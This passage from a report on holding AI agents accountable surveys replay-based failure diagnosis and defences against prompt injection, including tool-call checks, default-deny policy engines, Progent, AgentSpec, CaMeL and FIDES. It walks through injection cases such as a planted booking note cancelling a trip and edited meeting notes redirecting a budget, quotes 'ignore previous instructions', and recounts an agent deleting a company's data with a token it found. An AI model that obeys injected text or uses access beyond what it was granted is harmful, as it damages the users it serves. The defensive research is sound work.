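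The definition that Chen and colleagues use makes assigning blame difficult in a different way. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses the error, they attribute the failure to the second agent, because the system could still have recovered until then. This convention is sensible for debugging, but it depends on who was supposed to check what, which is a question about duties as well as causes. If the airline's developer and the reservations company each assumed that the other would check cancellations, the log won't show which of them was supposed to do it.

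### Testing causes by replay

Even a careful reading of a log can't separate the cause of a failure from something that merely happened in the same run. This is Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main objection to much of the research. They want anyone who blames an event in an agent's history to restore the agent to that point, change only that event, and let the agent continue.

Several research groups now do something similar. Ma and colleagues edited a plan or an instruction in failed runs and reran the rest, which rescued 18% of failures on one set of tasks and 28% on another. They found that different changes could each rescue the same run, so a failure may have more than one correct explanation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the model redo a step with its usual randomness and measures how much the chance of failure changes, but its tests used synthetic cases with known causes.

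*Who&When Pro* (2026) starts from successful runs. Its software replays the beginning of a run exactly and then injects an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the dataset keeps only the errors that turned a success into a failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the decisive step is known because the software inserted the error there. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those an agent makes by itself.

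The most current results come from Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, who tested 13 recent models on 62 failures in a simulated online retailer. The agents there handle tasks such as compensation for late deliveries and product recalls. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, which has 66 steps on average, and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software then restores the system to the moment before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. As a control, it also restores the same moment five times with the agent's original action. The score is

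successes with the replacement ÷ 5 − successes with the original action ÷ 5.

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the replacement action and in none with its original action, the diagnosis scores 80 percentage points. The runs with the original action serve as a control, because agents sometimes recover on a second try without help.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to support a ranking, and there were five failures that no model repaired. These results are far more encouraging than the early accuracy figures, although Canale and Soulis chose failures that small models made repeatedly, in a simulation they could restore perfectly. The score also counts any successful repair, so a good action at step 50 may rescue a run that went wrong at step 10. This is useful to the retailer but does not identify the original mistake.

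A model's skill at explaining failures afterwards was also a poor guide to its skill at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at explaining failures from a complete log, but it was the weakest of five supervisors at monitoring live runs and stepping in before an irreversible action.

Outside a simulation, an investigator also has to establish that the restored system matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states were missing the current position in the random-number sequence that determined which calls would fail, and including it eliminated the divergence.

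The experiment used no language model, and the task's final result never changed, so it is unclear how often such differences would mislead a real investigation. But they are easy to miss, because an investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have found perfect agreement.

### Reasons that the model writes down

Reading an agent's own explanation seems to be a simpler way to find out why it acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a user can ask for an explanation afterwards. According to one headline about the PocketOS deletion, the agent had "confessed in writing".

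A model generates such a confession after the event, from the text in its context. If that text includes the deletion command, the model can describe the deletion accurately. But its description of its motives is also generated text, and the user cannot independently check it against the computation that produced the command. Reasoning that the model writes before acting is more informative because it becomes part of the context and can influence the action, though it may still omit other factors that influenced the action.

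An airline could test this on the cancelled holiday by running the agent many times with the note and many times without it, then comparing the decisions and the written reasoning. If the agent cancels only when the note is present, but its reasoning cites the fare rules and never mentions the note, the reasoning has left out the cause. The airline couldn't discover this from a single transcript, even if the reasoning in it sounded sensible.

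Some influences on a model are unlikely to appear in any explanation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that placed the same wrong claims in different parts of a model's context, so that each claim appeared to come either from the model's own earlier thinking or from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the apparent source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the error by 23 to 93 percentage points. The experiment didn't test written reasoning, but a model that accepted the claim could easily argue for it, and a reader of that argument would not learn how much the apparent source had mattered.

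Jenkins and colleagues argue that no one should rely on an explanation for oversight or liability unless it is faithful to what the system did. They also warn that a confident account from an agent can make a supervisor too trusting. The agent's written reasoning can still give investigators a lead. For example, if the agent wrote that a token was limited to a test environment, they can check whether it was.

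### Human organisations are opaque too

Companies are also opaque. A passenger can't know what a call-centre clerk was thinking, and a decision in a large firm may pass through a dozen people who remember it differently. Courts and regulators still hold firms to account, so it is fair to ask why an opaque model should make accountability harder.

This reply is largely right about compensation. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system its chatbot was, and Rivers decided the case anyway. When the airline also failed to provide evidence about the bereavement fare, he accepted Moffatt's figure. A tribunal can deal with some opacity by making the party that holds the evidence bear the consequences of not producing it. If the law makes the airline liable for the cancelled holiday, the customer doesn't need to know which component failed.

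The reply is weaker when the airline tries to recover the money from its suppliers, because that dispute does depend on which component failed. A tribunal can't draw the same inference against a company that never had the evidence. The reply is also weaker where liability depends on fault. Courts have long experience judging whether a clerk was carefully trained and supervised, but much less judging whether an agent was carefully tested.

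Accountability is also meant to prevent future mistakes. An airline can question a clerk, retrain her or move her to other work, and the risk of losing her job gives her a reason to be careful. These measures don't work in the same way on a model, so the companies that build and deploy it must be held accountable, and they respond better if they know what to fix.

In one respect, though, an agent may be easier to investigate than a person. People also give unreliable accounts of their motives, and an airline cannot remove one note from the file and rerun a clerk's decision to cancel a booking. It can try this with an agent if it has kept the full context, the state of the booking system and access to the same version of the model. An airline that rents its model controls only the first two, so it would need the provider to keep the old version running for as long as customers can bring claims.

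## The case for deterministic checks on outputs and actions

Replaying a run may explain why an agent cancelled a customer's holiday, but by then the holiday is gone. Supporters of deterministic guardrails want to stop the cancellation before it reaches the booking system. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model can't reliably separate its operator's instructions from the other text it reads.
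2. Training can make failures rare, but an attacker can search for the inputs that still cause them.
3. An agent changes other systems only through tool calls, which have a fixed form that an ordinary program can check.
4. Developers should therefore enforce the limits on an agent's actions in a program that checks its tool calls.

In advice published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C tells developers to focus on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that constrain what the system can do, and to rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model. He is wary of filters that look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them endlessly. He also repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An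 airline that followed this rule would disable the agent's cancellation tool whenever the agent read a note that a stranger could have written. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

Security specialists at the training organisation SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud business AWS gave similar guidance in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes their summary, "The model is never the control". They want companies to apply the user's existing permissions when the agent retrieves data. If a person can't open a record in the normal application, an agent working for that person shouldn't be able to either.

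Better models break fewer rules. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the airline agent, the share of tasks with at least one violation of an enforceable rule fell from 52% to 20%. But they argue that a company at risk of a leaked database or an irreversible payment needs to know whether it can rule the action out, and a lower average doesn't show that. With their guardrails switched on, the rate was 0%. They note that this is true by construction, since the same checks block and count the violations.

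*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool call is a convenient place for a check because its arguments have known types, such as a number or a true-or-false value, whereas the model's reasoning is free text. This advantage shrinks when the argument is itself a program. If a tool runs any command the model writes, its argument still has a known type, a string, but a simple check can't predict what the command will do.

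The case for deterministic checks therefore covers only rules that can be written in terms of the tool, its arguments and facts that a program can look up. "Cancel only the logged-in customer's tickets" is such a rule, but "cancel only when it is in the customer's interest" isn't. The case also gives little support for checking messages to the customer, which can cause harm without any tool call, as those from Air Canada's chatbot did.

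### Six mechanisms

Hong and colleagues list six ways to enforce a rule outside the model, some from research on agents and others from ordinary software engineering.

| Mechanism | What the software does | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Checks a call against known facts before running it | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the customer |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output that doesn't have the required form | Accept only a well-formed call to an airline tool or a message to the customer |
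| Temporal rule | Controls the order of calls | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information-flow rule | Limits where data can go | Keep other passengers' details away from the agent |
| Fixed user confirmation | Asks the customer directly, without using the model | Show a confirmation button before cancelling |
| Response template | Shows fixed wording in place of generated text | Display a standard summary after a cancellation |

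Most of the enforceable rules in their three benchmarks need only API validation. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) The flown-flight check is an example, and a check on who owns the ticket is just as short:

```
def cancel_ticket(ticket_id, session):
    ticket = database.get(ticket_id)
    if ticket.user != session.user:
        return "Refused: this ticket belongs to another customer."
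    database.cancel(ticket)
```

In this version, the program gets the customer's identity from the login session, which the model can't change. Hong and colleagues instead added a `user_id` argument to the tool and had the model fill it in. Their check catches accidental errors, but an attacker who can mislead the model might get it to supply the ticket owner's ID, and the check would then pass.

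A temporal rule needs some memory of what has happened so far. Here the harness runs a check before every tool call:

```
def before_tool_call(tool, session):
    if tool == "authenticate_user":
        return "Allowed"
    if not session.authenticated:
        return "Refused: the customer must log in first."
    return "Allowed"
```

The login tool sets `session.authenticated` when it succeeds. The model can write that the customer has logged in, but writing it doesn't change the variable.

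Fixed user confirmation deals with the injected note that cancels next week's trip. The customer owns the ticket and hasn't flown, so the earlier checks let the cancellation through. This one puts the question to the customer:

```
def cancel_ticket(ticket_id, session):
    ticket = database.get(ticket_id)
    answer = show_buttons(
        "Cancel " + ticket.route + " on " + ticket.date + "?",
        ["Cancel trip", "Keep trip"])
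    if answer != "Cancel trip":
        return "Refused: the customer did not confirm."
    database.cancel(ticket)
```

The airline could tell the model to ask for confirmation, but a misled model might skip the question, word it badly or report an answer the customer never gave. The program instead takes the route and date from the database and waits for a button press. This check still works only if the customer reads the question. People who have to confirm every small step soon stop reading, so it makes sense to save the button for actions that are hard to reverse.

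A response template does a similar job for text. Air Canada might have avoided its dispute with Jake Moffatt if its software had answered questions about bereavement fares with the wording on the airline's web page. However, someone has to foresee the question and write the template, and some part of the system has to recognise when a customer asks that question.

### Default-deny policy engines

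A company with many tools may have rules scattered across their code, which makes the rules hard to review. A policy engine keeps them in one place. Before each call, the harness sends the engine the user's identity, the proposed action, the record it affects and any other relevant facts, and the engine returns a decision. The SANS and AWS guidance names Open Policy Agent and Amazon's policy language, Cedar, as systems for writing and applying such rules at scale.

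Default-deny means that the engine refuses every call that no rule allows. The guidance describes this as the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. Default-deny can't correct a rule that allows too much, but it helps when somebody forgets to write one. If the airline adds a tool for changing passengers' names and nobody writes a rule for it, the engine blocks every call to that tool. The developers then learn about the missing rule when a user complains, which is much less harmful than learning about it from an attack.

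A default-deny rule also works from the first call, whereas under the guidance, companies should collect at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning systems that look for unusual behaviour. The agent is already running during that time.

A check can also refer an action to a person. Under the guidance, high-impact actions go to a human however confident the system is. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the software company Coralogix, describes a similar scheme in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026), in which the system may run a read-only query automatically, require approval for a change to data and block a destructive action. He has products to sell, but his team tests the scheme sensibly, by trying to reach the same forbidden outcome by several routes.

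A policy engine that checked a "delete volume" tool would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion if the agent could also run commands. The agent had found a working access token and could have used it to send the request to Railway directly. Assaraf argues that the agent should never hold unrestricted credentials. The checking program can keep them and use them only for calls it has approved.

A check placed in front of the tools can still be non-deterministic. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a Google checkpoint in this position that uses a language model to make its decisions. The model compares each proposed call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. In Google's example, a finance agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. An ordinary program can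 easily check the address, but recognising unreleased results in the body of an email is much harder. The language model can attempt this, but its decisions may vary. A Google engineer recommends trying the policies without enforcement first and using other controls alongside them.

People can misunderstand a rule even when they can inspect it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to policies that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part, the reviewers were 39% accurate. Their accuracy rose to 93% when they had a tool that works out precisely which requests a policy allows and describes them in readable form. Language models were a poor substitute for the tool because their fluent explanations contained mistakes about what the policies permitted. A company with a large rule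 set will probably need this kind of analysis tool as well as careful reviewers.

### Progent: a new policy for each task

A fixed policy suits an airline agent better than a personal assistant. The assistant needs to send email for some tasks, but a policy that always allows email would let an attacker steal the contents of the user's inbox. Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, writes a separate policy for each task.

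A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. In simplified form, a rule for sending Slack messages looks like this:

```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" },
    fallback return "Messages may go only to alice."
```

The fallback is what happens when the rule blocks a call. It can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither kind.

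Shi and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an assistant to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email contains a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The language model proposes adding the tools for this.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the language model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.
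4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to, but no rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call.

The obvious weakness is that a language model writes the policy, and by the fourth step it has read the attacker's text. It might propose a rule that allows the email. Progent therefore compares every proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

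A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P′ allows nothing that P didn't already allow. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. It treats any other change as an expansion, which needs approval.

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the current policy with the proposed one. Suppose the current policy allows refunds up to $50 and the proposed one up to $80. The solver searches for a call that only the proposed policy allows, finds one, such as a $60 refund, and classifies the change as an expansion. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

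Progent reduced the success rate of prompt-injection attacks in tests on two collections of attacks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the rate fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, which has ten scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist these attacks better on their own, but Progent also reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

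Those results are limited evidence for monotonic confinement, because in the main tests the system approved every expansion automatically, so the solver's verdict never blocked anything. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore came from a language model writing good policies and a program enforcing them exactly. Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it read any untrusted text and which cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so this review may be manageable.

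It is also hard to do well. In the example, the legitimate request to post on Slack and the malicious request to forward the inbox both arrive inside emails, and the solver classifies both as expansions, so the approver has to tell them apart. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this problem in a review of Progent, noting that hostile text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but an approver can still agree to the change.

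The same review objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that attacks on the agent's text remain possible. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't cover text and can't stop an attack that stays within the calls the task requires. For example, if an agent may book any hotel in Lisbon, an attacker can still use a dishonest listing to get the agent to book the attacker's hotel.

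### AgentSpec: rules that respond to events

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, take a different approach, in which people write rules that respond to events. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and an action to enforce. In this format, the airline could require a check on refunds to an unfamiliar card:

```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check !is_original_card
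enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to issue a refund, the software checks whether the money is going back to the original card. If it isn't, a person has to approve the refund. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or tell the model to reconsider. The last option guarantees much less because it returns the decision to the opaque model.

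Unlike Progent, AgentSpec allows an action by default if it triggers no rule. This makes AgentSpec easier to add to an existing agent, but the agent can do anything the rule writers didn't think of. Changes in the environment can also trigger rules. For example, a self-driving car may need to react when rain starts, even though its control software hasn't proposed a new action.

Wang and colleagues tested the system in three settings. For a programming agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and reported that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe code. But in their detailed results, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the researchers checked the code and found that the agent hadn't made the mistake in question. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or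 91%. In the category for side-channel vulnerabilities, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as timing, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

The second setting was a simulated household robot given dangerous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of these instructions, depending on the type of hazard, but it carried out none with rules in place. One rule used a list of objects that are allowed to get wet, which included houseplants but not laptops. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. In the third setting, a self-driving system complied with traffic rules in all eight scenarios in which it had previously broken them or got stuck.

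These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests. The experiments therefore show that the language can express such rules and that the software enforces them with a delay of milliseconds. They don't show how many dangers a rule writer would foresee in a new setting, though a further experiment gives some idea. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the robot after seeing a sample of the risky cases, and they caught 71% of the hazards in the remaining cases. It wrote the driving rules without any example scenarios, and they prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios tested.

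### Constraining text as the model generates it

The checks described so far accept or reject a tool call after the model has generated it. Grammar-constrained decoding instead prevents the model from generating a badly formed call. A grammar here is a precise definition of which strings are allowed, such as the rules of JSON, a common format for structured data.

Before the software draws each token, a separate program works out which ones could still lead to an allowed string. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the condition formally. If x is the text so far, v is a candidate token and L(G) is the set of strings that grammar G allows, then v is permitted only if

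there is some continuation y such that x followed by v followed by y is in L(G).

The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) uses the start of a JSON object as an example. After an opening brace, a simple grammar permits only a quotation mark, which begins the first field name, or a closing brace, which ends an empty object. The model can't produce any other token, even one to which it had assigned a high probability.

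Suppose the airline's booking tool has a `cabin` field that accepts only "economy" or "business". A customer asks for premium economy, and the model assigns a probability of 60% to "premium", 30% to "economy" and 10% to "business" (assuming each is a single token). The software removes "premium" and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. The tool call will now have a valid cabin, but not the one the customer asked for. A grammar that also let the model report a problem would have been better, because the agent could then have told the customer that the airline doesn't sell premium economy.

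According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), the method guarantees that every finished string is in the language of the grammar, provided the program that computes the permitted tokens is exact. It does not guarantee that the model will finish or that its output is correct. A well-formed call that cancels the wrong ticket passes, as does a well-formed sentence with a false claim about refunds, because a grammar that describes English sentences contains no information about the airline's fares.

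Speed used to be another objection, because a model's vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens and the software has to recompute the permitted ones at every step. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do most of this work in advance. They report computing the permitted tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for complex programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON. Generation then runs at close to its normal speed.

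A grammar can also block something the agent needs. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes systems in which the model marks its tool calls with special tags. If a developer makes the model answer in JSON, and the JSON grammar doesn't include those tags, the model can't call tools. An airline agent with this fault would give answers in valid JSON about a booking it had never looked up.

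### Testing an answer against a written policy

To check whether a statement about refunds is true, software needs the refund policy in a form it can reason about. AWS sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, describe it in detail in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

The service first uses language models to translate a policy document into variables and logical rules. Experts can review and correct the result before anyone uses it. When a chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the conversation into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (the chatbot's claim). An SMT solver then tests the conclusion against the rules.

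Suppose an airline's policy is that nobody can apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, and a customer who has already travelled asks about it. The main verdicts would work like this:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example of a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and the facts make the claim true | "You can't apply for the bereavement fare now" |
| Invalid | The rules and the facts make the claim false | "You can still apply within 90 days" |
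| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | "You'd have qualified if you had applied before the trip" |

The service has other verdicts for cases it can't settle, for example when the translations disagree or the facts contradict the policy.

An and colleagues give an example in which logic is more reliable than intuition. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can pay part of the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar of value, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

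Without credits, the price is $37.50 less 40%, plus $10, which makes $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, so the chatbot's answer seems right in this case. With credits, the discount shrinks and the fee rises to $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. The total is then $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, and the visitor can get in with six cents to spare. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", because the answer depends on whether the visitor uses credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer as valid.

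The solver is reliable once it has the right formulas, so most of the risk is in the translation. Errors can enter in several ways:

- The policy translation may be wrong or incomplete, especially if the original document is ambiguous. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.
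- A language model may misread the conversation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the written explanation of each variable as the most important factor in accurate translation. An airline with a variable for "travel date" would have to specify whether it means the first flight or the last.
- The policy may have no variable for a fact that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may accept the claim.

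To catch misreadings, the service has three models translate the same text and uses the solver to compare the translations. By default, all three must agree. This removes many random errors, but it doesn't help when all the models misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

An and colleagues report that the service is more than 99% sound, and the definition is important here. They define soundness as

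1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions).

In the main test, the logic-based service wrongly approved 10 of about 1,700 answers, for a score of 99.4%. This score counts only wrong approvals against a checker, so one that never approved anything would score 100%. The service approved 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%. Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, so an airline employee who relied on an approval would be misled about one time in 18 on questions like these. A panel of three language models that judged the answers directly was less cautious, approving 366 of the valid answers and 30 invalid ones.

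Marketing can obscure this trade-off. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. In the test above, the service classified 42.4% of all answers correctly, which is the usual measure of accuracy.

The full service is best described as a deterministic check with a learned part in front. It doesn't meet the definition of a deterministic guardrail, because language models translate each conversation before the check and may translate the same one differently each time. The service only reports its findings, so the airline's own software must decide whether to withhold the answer. AWS warns that the service doesn't protect against prompt injection, since it validates whatever text it receives. A reviewer can still use its reports to see which rules led to a verdict and how the models translated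 the answer.

### When supporters recommend these checks

Supporters recommend deterministic checks mainly for actions that are hard to undo, tasks whose rules someone can list, agents that read text from strangers, and regulated decisions.

Deterministic checks are most clearly justified for irreversible actions, because a mistaken deletion can destroy a company's data, while a mistaken refusal delays work by a few minutes. The SANS and AWS guidance therefore allows low-impact actions to run unattended when confidence is high. It also recommends keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, which would have protected PocketOS even if every other check had failed.

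Listing the rules is easier for an agent with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found five with general rules precise enough to verify, all for domain-specific agents. An airline can write down when a customer may cancel, but the maker of a general assistant would have to anticipate nearly everything people do with a computer.

Text from strangers strengthens the case because a company can no longer rely on the failure rate it measured in ordinary use.

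In regulated work, a company may also have to prove that it followed the rules. AWS recommends its logic-based checks for areas such as healthcare, insurance and mortgage approvals, where several conditions together determine an outcome and an auditor may want to see the reasoning. But much of this work also involves discretion, and AWS tells financial firms that automated reasoning needs precise, formal rules and isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgement. A bank could use it to confirm that a mortgage applicant's income meets the minimum, but not to decide whether the applicant's explanation for a missed payment is convincing.

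## The case for separating the plan from untrusted data

A check on tool calls can block forbidden calls, but the model still chooses among the permitted ones after reading whatever strangers have written. The injected note can cancel next week's holiday because the airline's rules permit that cancellation. Some researchers therefore want a stronger rule, under which untrusted text never determines an agent's actions. The system then has to decide on its actions before any model with access to tools reads the text.

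### The two-model pattern

Willison proposed the simplest version in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without reading their contents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that reading the contents could expose the privileged model to an injection.

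Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to email her a summary of her booking:

1. The privileged model requests the booking, and the software stores it as `#booking`.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise `#booking`. The software stores the answer as `#summary`.
3. The privileged model calls the email tool with `#summary` as the text.

If a note on the booking contains an instruction to cancel the trip, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't cancel anything. The privileged model could cancel the trip, but it sees only the word `#summary`.

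The injected note can still corrupt the summary, so that the customer reads, for instance, that her flight has moved to Tuesday. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a worse case. An agent gives the quarantined model Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, and asks it to draft a reply. The email gets the model to quote the notes, and the agent sends them, using only tool calls that were in the original plan.

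### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), protects the data as well as the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
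2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns the fact in a fixed form, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it), and keeps track of these labels as the program combines values.
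4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy. This is a Python function that examines the arguments and their labels, then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

CaMeL's labels are called capabilities. Each label only describes a value, and the policy determines what the agent may do with that value. The capabilities in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy, by contrast, carried permission to use a file.

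### An address in the meeting notes

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to send the budget to Bob, at the address in Monday's meeting notes. The privileged model writes:

```
notes = read_file("monday-notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
budget = read_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An outside contractor can edit the notes, and he has replaced Bob's address with his own. The privileged model never reads the notes, so the program is exactly what the user asked for. The quarantined model correctly extracts the address that the notes list as Bob's. But the last line of the program then sends the budget to the contractor. Isolating the plan stopped him from adding a tool call, but it didn't stop him from changing an argument to an existing one.

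With CaMeL, the two important values have labels by the time the interpreter reaches the last line:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `address` | Meeting notes, which outsiders can edit, and the quarantined model | Everyone with access to the notes |
| `budget` | The finance folder | The user, Bob and Carol |

Suppose the company's policy lets the agent email a file only to people who already have permission to read it. The contractor doesn't have permission to read the budget, so the interpreter blocks the call. If nobody has tampered with the notes, Bob's real address passes the check and the agent sends the budget.

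This policy still lets the contractor substitute Carol's address. The budget would then go to the wrong colleague, but only to someone who could already open it. A stricter policy could require the address to come from a trusted source, such as the user or the staff directory. That would block the substitution, but also the honest request, because the user asked for an address from the notes. The labels record where the address came from, not whether it is really Bob's, so somebody has to approve it or look it up elsewhere.

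### FIDES: labels inside the agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system. FIDES also labels data and checks a policy at each tool call, but it keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks one step at a time.

Every piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the system derives something from data x and y, it combines the labels:

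- readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If a stranger could have written either file, the summary is untrusted.

FIDES also gives each model output the combined label of the whole context, because it is hard to establish which parts of the context influenced the output. A single untrusted email would therefore make every later decision untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides data in variables, as in the two-model pattern, but only when showing it to the model would make the context's label more restrictive.

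FIDES has two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** A call with real consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the model chose it in a trusted context.
- **Permitted flow.** Data may go out only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

Enforcing permitted flow alone wouldn't stop an injection from triggering an action, but it would limit what the attacker could steal. A developer can also set requirements for individual arguments. For example, an email's recipient must be trusted, but its text may come from a web page.

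Costa and colleagues prove that the system can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of a database that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. An outsider can't distinguish d₁ from d₂. Explicit secrecy requires that

the outsider can't distinguish g(d₁) from g(d₂) either.

The guarantee means that tool calls don't copy secrets to places where an outsider can see them. But the definition assumes a fixed sequence of calls, and a real agent may choose its calls based on a secret. If the airline's agent orders a wheelchair from a contractor whenever a passenger's file mentions a certain illness, the order reveals something however little text it contains. The guarantee doesn't cover these indirect leaks or leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property, but it would essentially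 prevent an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. Settling for the weaker guarantee is a sensible compromise, similar to one that web browsers make.

The guarantee also holds only if the labels and policies are correct and the user and tools can be trusted. The assumption about the user may not hold for the airline, because its users are customers and some of them may be attackers. CaMeL relies on the same assumption, so with either system the airline would still need its check on who owns a ticket.

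### How the systems performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21, because its model could still reveal hidden text and act on it. With policy checks, neither carried out any. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them.

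The zero is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. A company doesn't know which attacks it will face, so it would have to label its data by guessing which fields a stranger could write to.

The reduction in completed tasks is easier to interpret. The table shows results without attacks for OpenAI's o1, the stronger of the two models tested. The last column shows the share of tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

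| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks where the plan depends on the data |
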